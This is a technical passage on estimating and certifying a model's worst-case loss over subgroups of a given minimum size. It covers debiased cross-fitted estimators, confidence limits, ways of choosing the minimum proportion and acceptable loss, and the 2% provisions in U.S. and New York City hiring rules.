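Subbaswamy and colleagues tested a real diagnostic model with a subgroup size of 60% and found that the worst subgroup depended on which features they let shift. When they let the distribution of all the features shift, its age distribution differed substantially from that of the actual patients. The age distribution stayed the same when they let only test ordering shift.

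Deciding which variables to hold fixed requires some knowledge of causes. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a test that doctors order based on a patient's age and illness. If an evaluator holds only illness fixed and makes testing more common, the distribution of patients' ages also changes, because tested and untested patients differ in age. A real change in testing policy would not change that distribution, so the evaluator should hold both age and illness fixed. More generally, Subbaswamy and colleagues say that such a shift can represent a change of policy only if the fixed variables account for any common causes of the decision and its consequences.

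### Worst cases that match no real group

Even with sensible variables held fixed, the worst case may be one that would never occur. In an example from Thams and colleagues, a model predicts a disease from whether a patient had a laboratory test and, if so, the result. Doctors test sick patients more often than healthy ones, so a test order is evidence of disease. The example keeps the share of sick patients fixed and lets test ordering shift. With a subgroup size of 20%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

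This happens because the method takes the worst 20% of the healthy patients and the worst 20% of the sick ones. If at least 20% of healthy patients had the test, everyone selected from that group can be a tested patient. If at least 20% of sick patients did not have it, everyone selected from the sick can be untested. Even a 20% minimum therefore allows any practice that applies to a fifth of patients to become universal in the selected subgroup. In this example, any subgroup size below about 27% leads to the same absurd hospital, which tests all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones.

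The problem also arises in methods that do not hold variables fixed. When there are many attributes, the worst subgroup can combine people from unrelated parts of the population who share only a high conditional risk. It need not match any community, clinic or demographic category.

The usual reply is that a test covering every combination of attributes, rather than a list of groups chosen in advance, will include some contrived groups.

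I find this reply convincing for a model that passes the test, but less so for one that fails.

If W_α is within the limit, every real group of that size is too, even though some of the other subgroups are artificial. If W_α is above the limit, the evaluator has to look at who is in the worst subgroup to find out whether any real group is affected. Thams and colleagues prefer to limit directly how far testing rates can move, but regard the two approaches as complementary.

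Subbaswamy and colleagues' 2024 framework automates this inspection. They applied it to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 stays and 91 attributes. They found the 10% of stays on which the model performed worst, then used a second algorithm to describe them with simple rules of up to three attributes each. This produced 13 groups that a doctor would recognize, such as the 562 patients with anemia and a nonspecific lung disease. In that group, the model had an 81% chance of ranking a patient who deteriorated above one who did not, compared with 98.6% overall.

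An exhaustive search of 34,716 groups defined by at most two attributes found 748 that the model served badly, including all 13 on the framework's shorter list. Many of the 748 overlapped heavily, so the shorter list left out less than the difference between 13 and 748 implies. In simulations with one planted badly served group, the framework found it 83% of the time and the exhaustive search 95%, although the difference was not statistically significant. The exhaustive search also becomes impractically slow as the number of attributes grows.

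## Estimating the worst case and the threshold from limited data

The hospital's conditional risks were given in advance, but a real evaluator only sees individual losses. A record shows that the model misdiagnosed one 71-year-old from a village, but not the error rate for all such patients. With two yes-or-no attributes, the evaluator can estimate the conditional risks by averaging the losses in each of the four cells, because each cell contains many records. With exact age, income and thirty laboratory values, hardly any two patients share a cell, so averaging within cells returns the individual losses. The worst subgroup would again consist of the patients whom the model happened to misdiagnose.

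Evaluators therefore train a second model, a regression, to predict the first model's loss from the attributes Z. The regression's errors carry over into the estimates of the worst-case loss and the threshold.

### The procedure step by step

In their 2021 conference paper, Li and colleagues fit the regression on half of the records, averaged its highest predictions on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the two results. Their 2024 version, which adds a correction and a confidence interval, works as follows for a chosen minimum proportion α.

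1. Split the evaluation records into K equal folds, say five.
2. Set one fold aside. On the other four, fit a regression that predicts each case's loss from Z with the smallest squared error. Any machine learning method will do. Its prediction, μ̂(Z), is the estimated conditional risk.
3. On the same four folds, find the cutoff q̂ that separates the highest share α of predicted risks from the rest. This is their (1 − α) quantile.
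4. On the fold set aside, average the highest share α of predicted risks, using the dual form with μ̂ in place of μ.
5. On that same fold, take the cases whose predicted risk is at least q̂ and add up their actual losses minus their predicted risks. Divide the sum by α times the number of records in the fold, and add the result to the average from step 4.
6. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the K results.

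The folds separate the records used to train the regression from those used to test it. Without them, a regression that had memorized individual losses would look perfect. Step 3 needs only the attributes, so unlabeled records, which are easy to obtain, can help to set the cutoff, as Li and colleagues point out.

With n records in total, the 95% confidence interval has the usual form, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × σ̂/√n. One part of the variance σ̂² measures how much the predicted risks vary above the cutoff, and the other measures how much actual losses scatter around the predictions among the selected cases.

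Li and colleagues calculate the threshold proportion separately, using the averages from step 4 without the correction from step 5. These averages never rise as α grows, so the evaluator can find the threshold by bisection. The evaluator tries 50% first, then 25% if the average is within the acceptable loss or 75% if it is not, and so on. Ten steps locate the threshold to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The evaluator does this for each fold and averages the thresholds.

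### What the correction removes

Regressions tend to pull extreme values towards the middle. Suppose the hospital's regression predicts a risk of 0.38 for older country patients, whose true risk is 0.50, and 0.18 for younger country patients, whose true risk is 0.20. Its predictions for city patients are right. At α = 20%, the patients with the highest predictions are the country patients, and their average prediction is 0.25 × 0.38 + 0.75 × 0.18 = 0.23, which is below the true worst-case loss of 0.275. Step 5 compares the predictions with these patients' actual outcomes and finds that actual losses are higher by 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.045 on average. Adding this to 0.23 gives 0.275.

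The correction can also lower the estimate. Suppose a model's conditional risk is 0.10 for every patient, but the regression fits noise and its predictions are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.15. The highest fifth of predictions average 0.14. In the held-out fold, the patients with those predictions have an average loss of 0.10, so the correction is −0.04.

Statisticians call this debiasing. The corrected estimate is still wrong if the regression selects the wrong people, but that error is much smaller. If no prediction is off by more than e, only people whose true risk is within about 2e of the cutoff can end up on the wrong side of it. Their share of the population is roughly proportional to e, and each mistaken swap involves two people whose true risks differ by at most about 2e, so the remaining error is proportional to e². Halving the regression's error halves the error of the uncorrected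 estimate but quarters that of the corrected one.

This benefit does not extend to the threshold calculation. In the smoothing example, the uncorrected averages reach the acceptable loss of 0.25 at α = 14.3%, but the true threshold is 22.9%. A certificate for every subgroup of 14.3% or more would be false, since the worst subgroup of that size has an error rate of about 0.305.

An evaluator can avoid this by computing the corrected estimate at many proportions and reading the threshold from that curve. The corrected values may go up and down slightly as α grows, which makes bisection unreliable. Kallus (2022) meets the same problem in *Treatment Effect Risk* when estimating the average effect of a policy on the people it affects worst. He sorts the estimates so that they change in one direction, which can only improve their accuracy. In the smoothing example, the corrected curve gives the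 right threshold of 22.9%, because the regression ranks the four cells correctly even though two of its predictions are too low.

### How fast the regression must improve

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for an ordinary average. The main condition is that the regression's largest error over all values of Z shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). When n, the number of records, grows eightfold, 1/√n falls by a factor of about 2.8 and n^(−1/3) by a factor of 2. The regression can therefore improve more slowly than the final estimate, which matters because the error of flexible machine learning methods usually shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Without the correction, the final estimate's error could shrink as slowly as the regression's.

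A slower rate is enough by the e² argument. If e is about n^(−1/3), then e² is about n^(−2/3), which is smaller than 1/√n when n is large. By the same arithmetic, an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) should be enough, and Kallus proves his result under that weaker condition.

An evaluator cannot check such a condition on a single dataset, because it describes what would happen as the data grew. It also concerns the regression's largest error anywhere, so a bad estimate of the risk for one rare type of patient is enough to violate it, and the evaluator is looking for rare types with high losses.

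The theorem also requires that no large group of cases be tied at the cutoff. Yes-or-no attributes create such ties, as in the hospital's four cells. Subbaswamy and colleagues break them by adding a random amount to each predicted risk before finding the cutoff. This changes the worst-case loss by no more than the largest amount added, which was 0.00001 in their experiment.

In a simulation, Li and colleagues made a model fail on the roughly 5% of cases with the highest values of one attribute. With α = 30%, the estimate approached the true worst-case loss of 0.647 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000 records. This is an easy test of the regression, since Z contained only the attribute that mattered.

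### A dispute about the cutoff

The estimator that Subbaswamy and colleagues published in 2021 is almost the same, but in step 4 it reuses the cutoff η estimated on the other folds, while Li and colleagues find the best cutoff again on the held-out fold. Li and colleagues object that reusing the cutoff makes it a second estimated quantity whose errors also need correcting. They say that Subbaswamy and colleagues' proof is incorrect and that the estimator does not appear to be debiased. If they are right, the estimator's confidence intervals may be too narrow or in the wrong place.

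The objection can be tested by checking how much a small error in the cutoff changes the result. The quantity in question is

T(η) = η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] / α.

If η rises by a small amount d, the first term rises by d. The excess over η falls by d for everyone above the cutoff, so the second term falls by d × P(μ(Z) > η) / α. The slope is therefore

1 − P(μ(Z) > η) / α.

At the true cutoff, a share α of the population lies above η, so the slope of T with respect to η is zero. A small error in η therefore changes T only in proportion to the square of that error, and the cutoff needs no separate correction. Step 5 does not alter this because, with the true conditional risks, the difference between actual and predicted losses averages zero in any group defined by Z, wherever the cutoff is.

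The argument fails if many cases are tied at the cutoff. For the hospital at α = 10%, the cutoff is 0.20, and all the younger country patients have exactly that risk. The slope is 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 just above 0.20 and 1 − 0.20/0.10 = −1 just below, so any error in the cutoff changes the result in proportion to the error. But the theorems in both papers assume there are no ties, and Subbaswamy and colleagues have a way to break them.

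The appendix by Subbaswamy and colleagues contains the same zero derivative. Li and colleagues are right that the proof applies Danskin's theorem, which is about functions defined by an optimization, to a function that does not involve one, but the derivative is zero even without that theorem. Kallus also treats the cutoff as a separately estimated quantity and proves that rough estimates of it are good enough. The main criticism therefore seems mistaken, even if the published proof has flaws. In practice, an evaluator could use either estimator, and the quality of the regression matters far more than the choice between them.

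### Error bounds for a fixed number of records

The 1/√n result applies as the number of records grows without limit. For a fixed number of records and losses between 0 and a known maximum, Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in W_α is at most the sum of three terms, divided by α. The first term depends on how flexible the regression method is relative to the number of records, because a flexible method can fit noise. The second comes from random variation in the sample and shrinks like 1/√n. The third is the distance between the true conditional risk and the best approximation the regression method can produce, which more data cannot reduce. A more flexible method reduces the third term but increases the first.

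For large neural networks, the first term is so big that the bound is useless. A second bound replaces that term with how much worse the fitted regression predicts held-out losses than the best regression of its kind. But its luck term shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many records instead of four times. Both bounds show how the error depends on n and α, but an evaluator can't use them to calculate a number for a certificate because they contain an unspecified constant and the unknown distance from the third term.

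Because of the division by α, moving from α = 20% to α = 5% makes either bound four times as large.

Theorem 9 in the 2024 paper turns an error in the worst-case loss into an error in the threshold. Suppose that, at any given α, the uncorrected estimate of W_α is within U/α of the truth with 95% probability. The evaluator chooses a floor, say 10%. Then, with 95% probability, either the true threshold α* is below the floor, or it satisfies

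|α*/α̂ − 1| ≤ U / (average excess of predicted risk over the cutoff),

where α̂ is the estimated threshold. The cutoff is the one for the floor or for α̂, whichever proportion is smaller.

For the hospital, suppose α̂ is 22.9% and the predicted risks are right. The cutoff for the 10% floor is 0.20, and the average excess over it is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. If U is 0.003, so that the estimate at α = 20% is within 0.015 of the truth, the relative error in the threshold is at most 0.003/0.015 = 20%. The true threshold is then between 18.3% and 27.5%. An uncertainty of ±1.5 percentage points in the error rate therefore leads to an uncertainty of about ±4.6 percentage points in the threshold.

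The floor cannot be set arbitrarily low. With a floor of 3%, the cutoff would be 0.50, nobody's predicted risk would exceed it, and the theorem would give no bound. Li and colleagues conjecture that this difficulty is fundamental, because the worst-case loss at a small α depends on only a small part of the data.

### Why a poor regression flatters the model

With plenty of data, errors in the corrected estimate point in one direction. Let A be the group whose predicted risk is above the cutoff, and suppose that it makes up a share α of the population. Step 4 gives the average predicted risk in A, and step 5 adds the average actual loss in A minus the average predicted risk in A. The predicted risks cancel, so

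corrected estimate ≈ average actual loss in A.

The group A is a subgroup defined by Z with a share α of the population, so its average loss cannot exceed W_α. If the regression ranks everyone correctly, A is the worst subgroup and the estimate is right, but a bad ranking selects some other subgroup and usually makes the estimate too low. A poor regression can therefore make the threshold look smaller than it is and the certificate too optimistic.

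Suppose the hospital's regression learns that country patients fare worse but misses the effect of age. It predicts 0.275 for every country patient. The correction leaves this unchanged, since 0.275 is their true average. No group appears to exceed the acceptable loss of 0.30, so the estimated threshold is 0. The true threshold is 15%, because older country patients have an error rate of 0.50.

Kallus proves the corresponding result for policy effects, where the worst outcomes are the lowest. He counts it as an advantage because he wants to show that a policy harms people, and a poor regression can only understate the harm. In his case study of French job seekers, he deliberately used a simple linear regression and still found, with 90% confidence, that replacing privately run counselling with a public programme would on average hurt a group making up about 56% of the job seekers. The same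 error is dangerous for an evaluator who wants to certify that no large group fares badly. If the corrected estimate is clearly above the acceptable loss, the model has failed even if the regression is poor, but if the estimate is below, the model may have passed only because the regression missed the worst group.

The evaluator can partly guard against this by trying several regression methods and using the highest corrected estimate. Apart from sampling noise, none of the estimates can exceed the true worst case, so the highest one is closest to it.

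Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the usual techniques for preventing overfitting can smooth over small regions with high losses, so the estimated worst-case loss for small subgroups may be too low unless the dataset is large. Li and colleagues plotted actual and predicted losses for two models that classify satellite images, and found that the regression underestimated the extreme losses. Some mismatch is expected because actual losses vary more than conditional risks, but they concluded that simple regressions may consistently underestimate them. The underestimate was larger for the model they had already judged less robust, so their comparison still held. They call this fortuitous, and with a different pair of models the error might have reversed the ranking.

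The correction cannot fully solve this problem. Step 5 restores the right level if smoothing lowers the predictions for the worst group but leaves it at the top of the ranking. Smoothing can also blend a small, badly served group into its better-served neighbours, so the procedure no longer selects that group and step 5 cannot correct its estimate.

The dual form in step 4 adds a smaller bias in the same direction. It takes the lowest value over all cutoffs, and with few records that minimum partly fits the noise in the fold, so the result is on average a little below the true tail average of the predictions.

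### Issuing a certificate with a stated confidence

An estimate that is right on average is below the truth about half the time. To certify a model, the evaluator should therefore compare the acceptable loss with an upper confidence limit. For 95% confidence, this limit is the corrected estimate plus 1.645 × σ̂/√n. The model passes at that α if the limit is at or below the acceptable loss.

The evaluator also wants the smallest α at which the model passes, which means running many tests. Running more tests usually raises the chance that at least one gives a false pass. The standard remedy is to make every test stricter. For example, when testing several models at once, *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of models.

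A certificate does not need this if the evaluator tests proportions in a fixed order, starting at 100%, and stops at the first failure. For example, the hospital's true threshold is 22.9%, so the model is acceptable at 25% and above. If the evaluator tests 100%, 95%, 90% and so on, the first proportion at which the model could wrongly pass is 20%. It can get a false certificate for 15% or 10% only if it first passes at 20%, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The chance of any false certificate is therefore also at most 5%, however many tests follow.

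The argument works because the true W_α never falls as α shrinks, so a model that is unacceptable at one proportion is unacceptable at every smaller one. Snell and colleagues describe the same shortcut in earlier work on tuning a model's settings. Bisection is unsuitable here because, if the upper limits go up and down, it can skip a proportion that fails and stop at a smaller one that passes by chance.

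With 1,000 records, a perfect regression, and estimates that happen to equal the true values, the hospital's upper confidence limit reaches 0.25 at α = 30%. The hospital would then certify 30% rather than the true threshold of 22.9%, because the limit allows for sampling error. The limit does not allow for a poor regression. If the regression selects the wrong group, the limit is valid for that group's loss but is not guaranteed to hold for the worst group's.

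### Upper limits that need no regression

An evaluator who does not trust the regression can use the raw losses instead. Ranking individual losses is the strictest choice of Z, so the average over the worst fraction α of losses is at least as high as W_α for any other choice. An upper confidence limit on this average is therefore also an upper confidence limit on W_α.

Snell and colleagues derive such limits without assuming anything about the shape of the loss distribution. They sort the observed losses and, for each one, compute an upper limit on the share of the population that could have a higher loss. These upper limits all hold at once at a given confidence level. From them, they compute the highest average loss that the worst share α of the population could have.

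The simplest version uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 95% confidence, the true share of cases above any given loss exceeds the observed share by at most √(ln 20 / 2n), which is 3.9 percentage points for n = 1,000 records. The calculation therefore allows for an unseen 3.9% of cases at the maximum possible loss. At α = 5%, these hypothetical cases make up more than three quarters of the tail, so the limit depends little on how the model performed. Snell and colleagues use a different statistic that is more sensitive to the highest losses.

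More data makes even the simple version usable. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, had language models write new rules for tasks such as assigning work to servers. They compared each new rule's cost with the old rule's on the same workloads and averaged the worst 5% of differences. A rule got a certificate if the 99% upper limit on this average was below zero, meaning the new rule was better on average even in its worst 5% of cases. They used about 28,000 workloads, and at that sample size the unseen share is only about 0.9 percentage points.

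Karimi and colleagues certified 24 of 35 rules. On one task, deciding where to place servers, all five new rules had a measured average below zero, but only three passed. They call results like the other two inconclusive, which is a useful practice for any certificate of this kind because failing to prove a model acceptable does not prove it unacceptable. Their method also requires a known ceiling on how much worse a new rule can be. They work out this ceiling by hand for each task and warn that a high one makes the certificate overly cautious.

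*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) later reduced this excess caution. Its method sorts n past losses, which divide the possible range into n + 1 intervals. If future losses come from the same distribution, every way of spreading them over these intervals is equally likely. The method rounds each future loss up to the top of its interval and calculates how high the tail average could be. The result applies to a future batch of a given size.

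They tested this by tuning an image-labelling model to keep its tail loss under a set limit, using 200 past cases and repeating the experiment 1,000 times. The loss was the share of objects the model missed. With the statistic of Snell and colleagues, the tail loss stayed under the limit in every run, but by an average of 0.325, so the tuning was far stricter than necessary. The new method reduced the average gap to 0.082 and kept the loss under the limit in 95.9% of runs. A third method, which assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, succeeded in only 84.1% of runs, short of the required confidence. The interval of Li and colleagues relies on a similar assumption, so evaluators should be wary of it when they have only a few hundred records.

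For right-or-wrong losses, the raw route has a more basic drawback, which is that the threshold is just the error rate divided by the acceptable loss, as it is when Z contains everything. The hospital would replace its error rate of 0.099 with an upper confidence limit, which is 0.099 + √(ln 20 / 2n) by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages. The table compares the resulting certificates with those from the regression route, again assuming a perfect regression and estimates that equal the true values.

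| Records | Certified proportion, with regression | Certified proportion, without regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.0% | 55.1% |
| 10,000 | 25.1% | 44.5% |
| 100,000 | 23.6% | 41.1% |
| Unlimited | 22.9% | 39.6% |

Sharper bounds for error rates would lower the last column somewhat, but no bound can bring it below 39.6%. An evaluator could report both numbers, since the larger one holds however bad the regression is, while the smaller one depends on whether the regression identified the right people.

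### How many records a small subgroup needs

With 1,000 records and α = 5%, the worst subgroup contains about 50 people. If the model misdiagnoses 25 of them, the estimated error rate is 50%, and the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%. A hospital with a maximum acceptable error rate of 40% could not tell whether the model meets that limit.

Even this assumes that the evaluator knows which 50 people to look at. With five folds, the regression trains on 800 records, about 40 of which belong to the worst group, and it has to learn what the group has in common from those 40. The held-out fold contains about ten more. That may be enough if Z has four cells, but if Z has dozens of attributes, many other sets of 40 patients will look equally bad by chance.

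Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 percentage points would require about 384 people in the worst subgroup, or about 7,700 records in total at α = 5% and about 38,400 at α = 1%. As a rough rule, the interval's width depends on α × n, the number of records in the tail, so reducing α from 20% to 5% doubles the width if the losses in the tail vary about as much as before. The theoretical bounds grow fourfold over the same range because they also allow for the worst possible errors in the regression. Subbaswamy and colleagues advise collecting more data if the intervals for small subgroups are too wide. Unlabeled records would help to place the cutoff, but the loss estimate would still come from the same 50 people.

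## Choosing the minimum proportion and the acceptable loss

Someone has to choose the minimum proportion α and the acceptable loss ℓ̄ before a worst-case evaluation can produce a pass or a fail. The two choices are one decision, because neither number means much without the other. Whether the hospital's diagnostic model passes depends on both.

| Minimum proportion α | Acceptable loss ℓ̄ | W_α | Result |
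|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.50 | Fail |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.275 | Fail |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.275 | Pass |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.236 | Pass |

When it is hard to choose a subgroup size, Li and colleagues suggest fixing ℓ̄ first and reading the proportion off the robustness curve. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue for the same order with a related measure that expresses change as a statistical distance instead of a proportion. They say analysts and engineers can use past data and knowledge of their field to settle on a tolerable loss of money or accuracy, but would find it much harder to name a plausible size for a shift.

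That argument is stronger for abstract distances than for α, since most people can picture a twentieth of the patients. Fixing ℓ̄ also only postpones the choice of α, because once the hospital learns that its threshold is 22.9%, it still has to decide whether that is small enough. Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. People accepted that evidence because an unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, would have needed an unrealistically large effect to explain the data, but this also required someone to judge how large an effect was realistic.

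### The smallest group the model has to serve

The most direct way to set α is to identify the smallest group that the model must work for and use that group's share of the data. In their warfarin dosing example, Li and colleagues suppose that the model should work for patients aged 50 or over in every racial group. The smallest of these groups makes up 5% of the data, so they set α to 5%. They call this smallest group a proxy group because the certificate then covers every group of that size that Z can define, including groups nobody named.

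An evaluator needs to know only the size of the proxy group, which helps where the law restricts collecting the attribute that defines it. Duchi and colleagues note that lenders in the United States may not ask loan applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. A lender could still take a racial group's share of the population from a census. But if Z contains neither race nor anything related to it, a certificate at the right α gives no information about the model's performance on that group.

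The weakness of this approach is that the answer depends on how finely the evaluator divides people. Splitting "50 or over" into two age bands makes the smallest group smaller, and then splitting by sex roughly halves it. Patients in these narrower groups have an equal claim to a working model. The evaluator cannot determine from the data where to stop dividing, so they need to justify the choice of proxy group on other grounds, such as a hospital's duty to serve a particular region.

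### How much the population may change

An evaluator who expects the population to change can choose α from the rule that W_α covers any population in which no type of case becomes more than 1/α times as common. The rule is easy to misapply when a group has parts that grow at different rates. Suppose the hospital opens a clinic and expects this mix of patients:

| Cell | Share at the hospital | Share at the clinic | Factor |
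|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, city | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Older, city | 30% | 15% | 0.5 |
| Younger, country | 15% | 35% | 2.3 |
| Older, country | 5% | 25% | 5 |

The overall share of country patients rises from 20% to 60%, a factor of three, which suggests an α of one third. The worst-case loss at that α is 0.197, but the model's error rate at the clinic would be 0.217, so the hospital would have promised a lower error rate than the model achieves. Older country patients become five times as common, so α has to be 20%, which gives a worst-case loss W_20% of 0.275. That limit is safe but rather high, because it allows both kinds of country patient to become five times as common at once.

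If the hospital knew the clinic's mix, it could multiply the clinic's shares by the conditional risks to get 0.217 directly, and would not need a worst case. The 1/α rule is useful when the evaluator can guess how large a change might be but not which patients it will involve. Its weakness is its reliance on that guess. No positive α covers a type of patient who is absent from the data, since any increase from zero is infinitely large in relative terms.

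### How many cases there are

Li and colleagues also base the choice of α on the size of the dataset relative to the complexity of Z. Estimating an error rate to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 384 people in the worst subgroup, so α needs to be at least about 38% with 1,000 records and about 4% with 10,000.

A small dataset limits what an evaluation can claim, but it is a poor reason for choosing a larger minimum proportion α. Which patients deserve a working model doesn't depend on how many records a hospital holds, and a developer who collected less data would face an easier test. It is better to choose α on other grounds and then check whether the data are sufficient. If the hospital has a duty to groups that make up 5% of its patients but can only measure groups of 20%, it should report the result at 20% and say that performance at 5% is still unknown.

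A planned study can avoid the problem. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, write that developers may need to make a study large enough to give a certain precision for subgroups, or may simply report each subgroup's performance with a confidence interval. A small pilot study helps greatly in working out the size.

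### The 2% provisions in hiring law

An evaluator might prefer a number that others have already defended, and American hiring rules seem to offer one. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, include a "four-fifths rule" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of a hiring procedure's adverse impact.

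The Guidelines exempt small groups from this exercise. Under *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016), employers should assess adverse impact at least once a year for each group that makes up at least 2% of the labor force in the area or 2% of the applicable workforce. A simpler version for employers with 100 or fewer workers calls for records on each race or national origin group that makes up more than 2% of the local labor force. Its stated purpose is to minimize paperwork.

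New York City has a similar provision for automated hiring tools. Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York, which took effect in May 2023, requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each category of sex, race and ethnicity, and for their combinations. The ratio is the category's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any category. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the audit data, but must justify doing so and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate.

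The federal provision may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its own regulations, though the Guidelines themselves remained in the federal code, as Mondaq noted. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, has put their repeal on its agenda, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. The National Law Review points out that the agenda item signals an intention and does not change the law. By October 2026 a proposal to rescind decades-old EEOC hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York's audit calculations are consistent with the federal ones, according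 to the city's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), but a federal repeal would not by itself remove the city's 2% provision, because the city wrote it into its own rules.

Even while both provisions are in force, their 2% threshold is a weak reason to set α to 2%. They let employers and auditors skip a calculation for groups below 2%, but do not guarantee anything for all the groups above it. An auditor checks the named categories one at a time, whereas a certificate at α = 2% covers every group that Z can define and that makes up at least 2% of the data.

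A worked example in the city's rules shows the difference. Of 2,571 applicants, 17 were Native American women, and the tool selected seven of them. Their impact ratio of 0.789 is the lowest of any category. The auditor could exclude this category, which would leave 0.806, just above four fifths, as the lowest ratio. Excluding it is statistically reasonable, since one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But Native American men and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women also fall below 2%, and the three categories together contain 73 people, or 2.8% of the applicants. A worst-case test at 2% would treat those 73 people as a possible subgroup, while an auditor could exclude all three categories.

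A category can meet a 2% minimum and still have too few people for a reliable rate. The second example in the city's rules has 168 applicants, so a category with four people makes up 2.4% and stays in the calculation. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, which ties them for the highest rate. If one of the four had scored on the other side of the median, their rate would have changed by 25 percentage points.

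### Averaging over several proportions

Any single α treats a subgroup just above it very differently from one just below. Li and colleagues propose averaging the worst-case loss over several proportions, with more weight on the ones that matter most. In symbols, the score is

∫ W_α dλ(α),

where λ is a set of weights that add up to 1. Putting half the weight on α = 5% and half on α = 100% gives the hospital's model a score of 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.099 = 0.30.

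Such a score is a weighted average over patients. Under the half-and-half weights, each patient in the worst 5% has a weight of 0.5/0.05 + 0.5 = 10.5, and everyone else has a weight of 0.5. A mistake on a patient in the worst 5% therefore counts 21 times as much as a mistake on anyone else. An evaluator may find it easier to judge whether that ratio is sensible than to defend the choice of 5%.

The weights λ can also be spread evenly over every proportion from 0 to 100%. The score is then the area under the robustness curve, which is 0.196 for the hospital. Each patient's weight is ln(1/t), where t is the share of the population that the model serves as badly as that patient or worse. This weight falls smoothly from 4.6 for a patient at the worst 1% mark to 0.69 for one in the middle.

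However, the score no longer guarantees much about any particular subgroup, so it is better for ranking models than for certifying one. A model with a worst-case loss of 0.40 at 5% and an average loss of 0.199 has the same half-and-half score as the hospital's model, although it makes twice as many mistakes overall and serves its worst group better. From the score of 0.30 alone, an evaluator can conclude only that the worst-case loss at 5% is at most 0.60, since the score includes half of that loss.

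### Very small minimums in training

Training with the smallest α that the data allow can ruin the model. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, train classifiers without knowing who belongs to which group. They limit the worst loss in any subgroup above a chosen size, then serve everyone else as well as that limit allows. The chosen size largely determines what such training can achieve.

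If there are only two diagnoses and patients with identical records can have different ones, the best possible model predicts the more common diagnosis for each record. Its error rate e is therefore the share of patients who have the rarer diagnosis for their record. If subgroups can depend on the true diagnosis as well as the record, one possible subgroup contains all of these patients plus, for each record, an equal number with the more common diagnosis. This subgroup makes up a share 2e of the population. Within it, the two diagnoses are equally common for every record, so any prediction based on the record is wrong half the time.

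Therefore, no model can have a worst-case loss below 0.5 when α is 2e or less. A coin toss, which ignores the patient's record, has a loss of 0.5 for every patient. If e is 5%, a developer who trains with an α of 10% or less cannot get a lower worst-case loss than a coin toss.

Duchi and colleagues avoid this collapse by leaving the diagnosis out of Z. The test then uses expected losses, and the best prediction for any record has an expected error rate of at most 0.5. But a very small α still makes training depend on few cases. With 10,000 training cases and α = 1%, only the worst hundred or so affect the current model's worst-case loss.

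### Where the acceptable loss comes from

In their 2024 study of a model that predicts patient deterioration, Subbaswamy and colleagues list published literature, the standard of care and existing models as possible sources for a performance limit. They used the overall score of a baseline model they had trained. The choice of source can lead to very different conclusions about the same model. For example, a hospital could base the limit on how often its doctors misdiagnose patients without any model, or on how often an older model does.

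| Cell | Share | New model | Doctors alone | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, city | 50% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Older, city | 30% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Younger, country | 15% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Older, country | 5% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.099 | 0.140 | 0.099 |

From these figures the hospital could set at least five limits.

| Limit on the new model | ℓ̄ | Threshold α* |
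|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rate | 0.25 | 22.9% |
| Doctors' average error rate | 0.14 | 59% |
| No worse than doctors on the same patients | 0 | 0 |
| Older model's average error rate | 0.099 | 100% |
| At most 2 points worse than the older model on the same patients | 0.02 | 25% |

An evaluator can set a fixed tolerance by comparing the benefit of a correct prediction with the harm of a wrong one. If a correct diagnosis saves an hour of a doctor's time and a wrong one wastes three hours, the model breaks even at an error rate of 0.25, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. This works only if the loss is on a scale that people understand. Few doctors could say how much squared error in the square root of a warfarin dose is too much, but they could say how far a dose may be from the right one. The evaluator could then count every dose outside that range as an error. A wrong diagnosis may also be worse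 for a patient who lives two hours from the hospital, and a single tolerance for everyone ignores this unless the loss accounts for the extra harm.

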